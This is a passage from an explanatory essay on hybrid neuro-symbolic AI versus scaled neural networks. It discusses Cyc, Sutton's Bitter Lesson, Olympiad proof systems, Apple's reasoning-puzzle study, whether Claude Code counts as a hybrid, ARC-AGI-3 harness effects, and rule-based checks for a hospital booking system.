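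*A-NeSI* (van Krieken, Thanapalasingam and colleagues, 2022) trains a second neural network to predict what the logic program would output. The program can produce as many training examples as needed by generating digit probabilities, drawing digits from them and adding the digits. The second network then provides a fast training signal for the network that reads the images.

This worked for numbers with 15 digits, where exact methods had timed out. The trained system used ordinary addition and got 75.9% of the sums right, about what we would expect from a reader that is 99% accurate on each of the 30 digits (0.99³⁰ ≈ 74%). When the second network predicted the sum instead, accuracy fell to 54.7%. The method did poorly on large Warcraft maps, finding the best path only 17% of the time, probably because the second network was too inaccurate to train the first one well.

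If engineers use the imitation only during training, the finished system can still follow the original rules, which hospital staff can read and edit. Using the imitation in daily operation as well would replace those rules with another opaque network.

### Writing and maintaining rules

Faster hardware doesn't reduce the work of finding out what the rules should be. The best-known attempt to write down general knowledge is Cyc, which the computer scientist Doug Lenat started in 1984. Its staff wrote facts in a formal language called CycL. Given that daughters are children, parents love their children and people smile when they see someone they love, a program could conclude that seeing your daughter would make you smile.

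According to Scientific American, Cyc now holds more than 25 million axioms. It has contributed to AI projects and inspired others, including Google's Knowledge Graph. But common-sense rules have exceptions. Not everyone loves their children, and people who do don't smile every time they see them. Each exception needs another rule or a qualification to an old one. The roboticist Leslie Kaelbling thinks that trying to turn common sense into mathematics was "almost surely a bad idea", though she is happy to use symbolic methods where they help.

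Maintenance also gets harder as a program grows, because a new rule can conflict with any of the existing ones. Fifty rules form 1,225 pairs, and MYCIN's 450 or so form about 101,000. Some conflicts involve three or more rules. The hospital can probably maintain a short policy on double bookings and closing times, but it shouldn't try to write rules for everything a patient might mean by "my chest has felt funny".

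Language models can now write many of the rules, but early attempts went badly. In 2023, Lenat and Gary Marcus reported asking GPT-3 to write a CycL version of a question about touching a blue object in the capital of France. The result looked convincing at first, but it contained errors, including one that made the date touch the object. GPT-3 is now very old, and newer models are far better at formal languages.

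Ly, Richards and colleagues (2025), in *NeuroSymbolic Approaches as a Vector for Assured Artificial Intelligence*, describe an automated pipeline for classifying aircraft in images. From a plain-language description, it generates the rules that link an aircraft's attributes to its type and the design of the hybrid that uses them. They say this greatly reduces the manual work. Stronger networks may therefore make hybrids easier to build as well as less necessary. People still have to check the rules, and if the rules interact, checking them can take longer than reading through a draft of them.

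### The bitter lesson

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that researchers keep overestimating the value of human knowledge. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Researchers build their own understanding of a problem into an AI system, which helps at first.
2. Progress then levels off, because the built-in knowledge doesn't improve as computers do.
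3. Computing power keeps getting cheaper, so general methods that can use more of it eventually win.

Sutton based his lesson on the history of chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In 2025, shortly after he won the Turing Award, he told Nature that the lesson still held and that adding "a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake", according to Scientific American.

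Expert systems and Cyc fit this pattern well. But Sutton recommends two general methods, learning and search, and search is a classical algorithm, so the essay isn't an argument against classical algorithms in general, though it is sometimes read that way. His chess example is Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching enormous numbers of positions. Stockfish, today's leading chess program, still relies on search alongside its neural network.

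People might write two kinds of rule for a chess program. One kind is advice about how to win, such as "Try to control the centre", and a network with enough practice may find something better. The other kind defines the game, such as "Bishops move diagonally". More data can't improve on a rule like this, and a program that had to learn it from examples would gain nothing and might get it wrong.

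At the hospital, too, Sutton's argument gives good reason to let a network learn which patients will miss their appointments, because a rule that predicts this is a guess. But a rule that nobody may be booked after 8 p.m. is a management decision, not a prediction, so past bookings can't show that it is mistaken.

Researchers also have some evidence that symbolic structure can help a network learn. On Pathfinder, Biberstein and colleagues cite earlier results in which a hybrid got 87.4% of the images right, compared with 71.4% for a purely neural method. On a harder version, the hybrid scored 89.5% and the neural method scored 49.8%, about the same as guessing. But those networks were far smaller than today's, so the results don't show how a much larger network would compare with the hybrid, which is the comparison Sutton cares about.

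Hardware may also explain part of the pattern. Graphics processors are very good at the dense arithmetic in neural networks, while the symbolic parts of most hybrids have run on ordinary processors. In *KLay*, Maene and colleagues refer to the "hardware lottery", the idea that a method can win because it suits the available chips. Their speed-ups suggest that some hybrids lost partly for that reason.

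Expert opinion is divided. When the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence asked its members in 2025 whether neural networks alone could match human intelligence, the vast majority said no, according to Scientific American. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had called neuro-symbolic approaches "incompatible" with how neural networks learn. That is wrong as a general claim, because the training methods described earlier let networks learn through a logic program or even an ordinary solver.

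### The Olympiad without a proof checker

Mathematics has provided one of the clearest tests of the bitter lesson. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, Google DeepMind's formal systems solved four of the six problems, but they needed people to translate the problems and took up to three days. A year later, an advanced version of the company's Gemini model solved five of the six within the contestants' time limit, reading the problems and writing its proofs in ordinary English. An experimental OpenAI model also solved five. Both models scored 35 of the 42 points, enough for a gold medal.

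This is strong evidence that a network can solve hard problems without a proof checker. Google DeepMind had an excellent symbolic system in 2024 and got a better result in 2025 without using one during the competition. The problems were different, but easier questions probably don't explain the whole improvement, because the 2025 system was also faster and needed no human translation.

Formal systems improved too. Harmonic, an American company, reported that its system Aristotle had solved five of the 2025 problems with proofs in Lean. So the symbolic approach still worked, but it was no longer necessary for that level of performance.

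Without a formal checker, people had to check the answers. Competition officials graded Gemini's proofs, and former medallists graded OpenAI's. That is practical for six problems but much less so for hundreds of research manuscripts, as OpenAI found when it had to withdraw three of its 722. The advantage of a formal checker here is reliability, although a proof in English can be easier for a mathematician to follow than one in Lean.

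### Apple's puzzle study

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Apple researchers tested language models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. They used four puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi, because they could make each one harder in small steps and check every move. The reasoning models did well on medium-sized puzzles but failed almost completely beyond a certain size. Near that point, the models started to write less reasoning, though they had room for more. Giving the models the correct algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi didn't help much.

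Marcus took this as evidence that language models "are no substitute for good well-specified conventional algorithms". He dismissed the replies as weak and noted that a widely shared one, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, began as a joke, was written with AI and contained errors.

Some of the objections are good regardless of where they came from. One is that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution. A boat that holds three people can't get six or more pairs across under the puzzle's rules, so the models couldn't have solved those puzzles.

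Another explanation is that the answers get too long. A tower of 15 discs needs 32,767 moves. At about ten tokens per move, that is over 300,000 tokens, more than the models could write. But length can't be the whole explanation, because the models were already failing at around ten discs. A ten-disc tower needs 1,023 moves, or roughly 10,000 tokens, which was within their limit.

A third objection is that small errors add up. Suppose a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time. Ten discs take at least 1,023 moves, so its chance of finishing without an error is 0.999¹⁰²³, or about 36%. For 15 discs, it is practically zero. The share of complete solutions can therefore collapse even if the model's understanding of the puzzle doesn't. Still, nobody should rely on such a model to carry out thousands of steps without external tools.

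The critics also pointed out that a model could write a program for the puzzle instead of listing the moves:

```
def hanoi(n, start, spare, goal):
    if n > 0:
        hanoi(n - 1, start, goal, spare)
        print("move disc", n, "from", start, "to", goal)
        hanoi(n - 1, spare, start, goal)
```

These five lines solve a tower of any height. This is a good defence of the language model, which can evidently produce the algorithm. But it is a weak argument against hybrids, because the solution is itself a hybrid in which the network writes the algorithm and a Python interpreter runs it.

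Models have improved since Apple's tests. In the Tufts robot study, GPT-5 usually planned the shortest solution, but those puzzles were much smaller than the ones that the models in Apple's tests failed to solve. The result is therefore weak evidence of how today's best models would do on a tower of ten discs.

### Is Claude Code a hybrid?

Marcus argues in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* that the most successful AI products are already hybrids. His main example is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, whose source code leaked. He describes a central component of 3,167 lines, with 486 branch points and up to 12 levels of nested if-then rules, running in a deterministic loop. He says Anthropic used classical code there because a language model alone was too erratic. He also counts AlphaFold, AlphaProof and the tool that lets ChatGPT run code as hybrids, and concludes that symbolic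 components can do more for AI than scale alone.

He is right that Claude Code isn't just a language model. It can search files, run tests and feed the errors back to the model, and these steps help. But his evidence doesn't show how much of its success comes from the classical code. He counts the code's branches but doesn't test Claude Code without them, or run the same software with a weaker model. If Claude Code would be nearly useless with a model from 2022, then better networks also account for much of its success.

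The other reply is that neuro-symbolic researchers usually meant something more specific than code with if-then statements, since web browsers and payroll systems contain thousands of those too. In DeepProbLog or a timetable solver, the rules represent knowledge about the task, and the program reasons with them. Much of the software around a language model instead passes messages, retries failed requests and checks permissions. If such code were enough to make a system neuro-symbolic, nearly every AI product would always have qualified, and the term would not distinguish one research programme from another.

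One commenter on Marcus's essay notes that OpenAI was already using simple text matching to check GPT-3's output for unacceptable content, and he sees such patches as an admission that pure scaling had failed. In his experience, Claude Code is very useful but still doesn't program well, and its symbolic parts mostly correct the results of wasteful generation.

A Python interpreter is harder to classify, but what a component does matters more to an engineer than its label. The interpreter in the Tower of Hanoi example carries out the algorithm, unlike code that retries a failed request.

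Even if we accept Marcus's broad definition, Claude Code is weak evidence that hybrids make neural networks easier to understand. He calls its symbolic code "a mess". A person would struggle to follow a component with 486 branch points, and reading it wouldn't explain why the model proposed a particular change to a program. The symbolic code does help with steering, because it can pause for the user's approval before the model runs a command. This is useful whether or not the code also makes the model better at programming.

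### ARC-AGI-3 and the harness

Engineers call the conventional software around a language model its harness. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, September 2026) shows unusually clearly how much a harness can matter. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small, game-like puzzles without instructions. Players have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things, and people can solve all of the puzzles.

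The foundation scored GPT-6 Astra in two ways on the same day:

| Harness | Score |
|---|---|
| Standard, the same for every provider | 62.7% |
| Provider Adapter, with context management designed by OpenAI | 99.9% |

A model can consider only a limited amount of text at once, and a long game can exceed that limit. Context management determines what is kept. If Astra discovers on its 12th move that blue tiles open doors, but the software has dropped that fact by the 500th, the model may have to discover it again.

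The comparison shows that a benchmark score can measure a whole system rather than the network alone. The second harness added 37 percentage points, more than many new models do. Anyone who compares two models on different harnesses may conclude that one model is more intelligent when the difference comes from the harness software.

The two scores don't isolate the contribution of symbolic reasoning, so they don't show that it solved the puzzles. Software that keeps useful notes isn't necessarily applying the rules of a game with a solver or a planner, and it may get the model itself to write the notes. To measure what symbolic reasoning contributes, researchers would have to run the same model on the same harness with and without a symbolic component.

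The scores over time support Sutton's view. When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best leading model scored about 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and Astra reached 62.7% on the standard harness in September. The foundation uses that last figure to compare Astra with other models, so most of the improvement probably came from the models themselves. A claim in March that networks couldn't do such tasks without a symbolic reasoner would have looked wrong by autumn.

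We can't learn from these scores why Astra made a particular move. A network that solves 99.9% of the puzzles may be as hard to interpret as one that solves 0.5%, and a developer who wants to forbid a certain move still needs a way to do it.

### When the network is already good

Suppose the hospital tests a new network on 10,000 requests and finds no double bookings. The true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000 (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). At 1,000 bookings a day, that would mean a double booking roughly every three days. A shield that checks the calendar before each booking would prevent these, provided the calendar is complete. The check takes very little computation, and it would never block a booking if the network made no such mistakes.

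Better networks can make some rules unnecessary, since a model that reliably follows written instructions needs less enforcement. But networks don't yet follow instructions reliably enough for strict requirements. With instructions alone, GPT-5.6 Luna met only 306 of 500 difficult rules about keywords. Those rules were chosen to be hard, and a hospital's rules might be much easier to follow, but a manager would have to test that.

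The choice is harder when the readable part makes the system less accurate. In their aircraft tests, Ly and colleagues compared a hybrid with an ordinary network on two sets of images. The hybrid scored 89.7% and 91.1%, while the network scored 92.1% and 92.5%. The hybrid therefore made about 30% more errors on the first set and 19% more on the second.

In return, an analyst can trace a wrong answer to the attribute that the hybrid misjudged, such as the number of engines. If someone reviews each classification and can correct the attribute, the hybrid might end up with fewer mistakes than the network. But the user gets lower accuracy and no benefit if nobody looks at the explanations. Similarly, a readable urgency score at the hospital is useful only if a nurse has the time to read it and the authority to change it.
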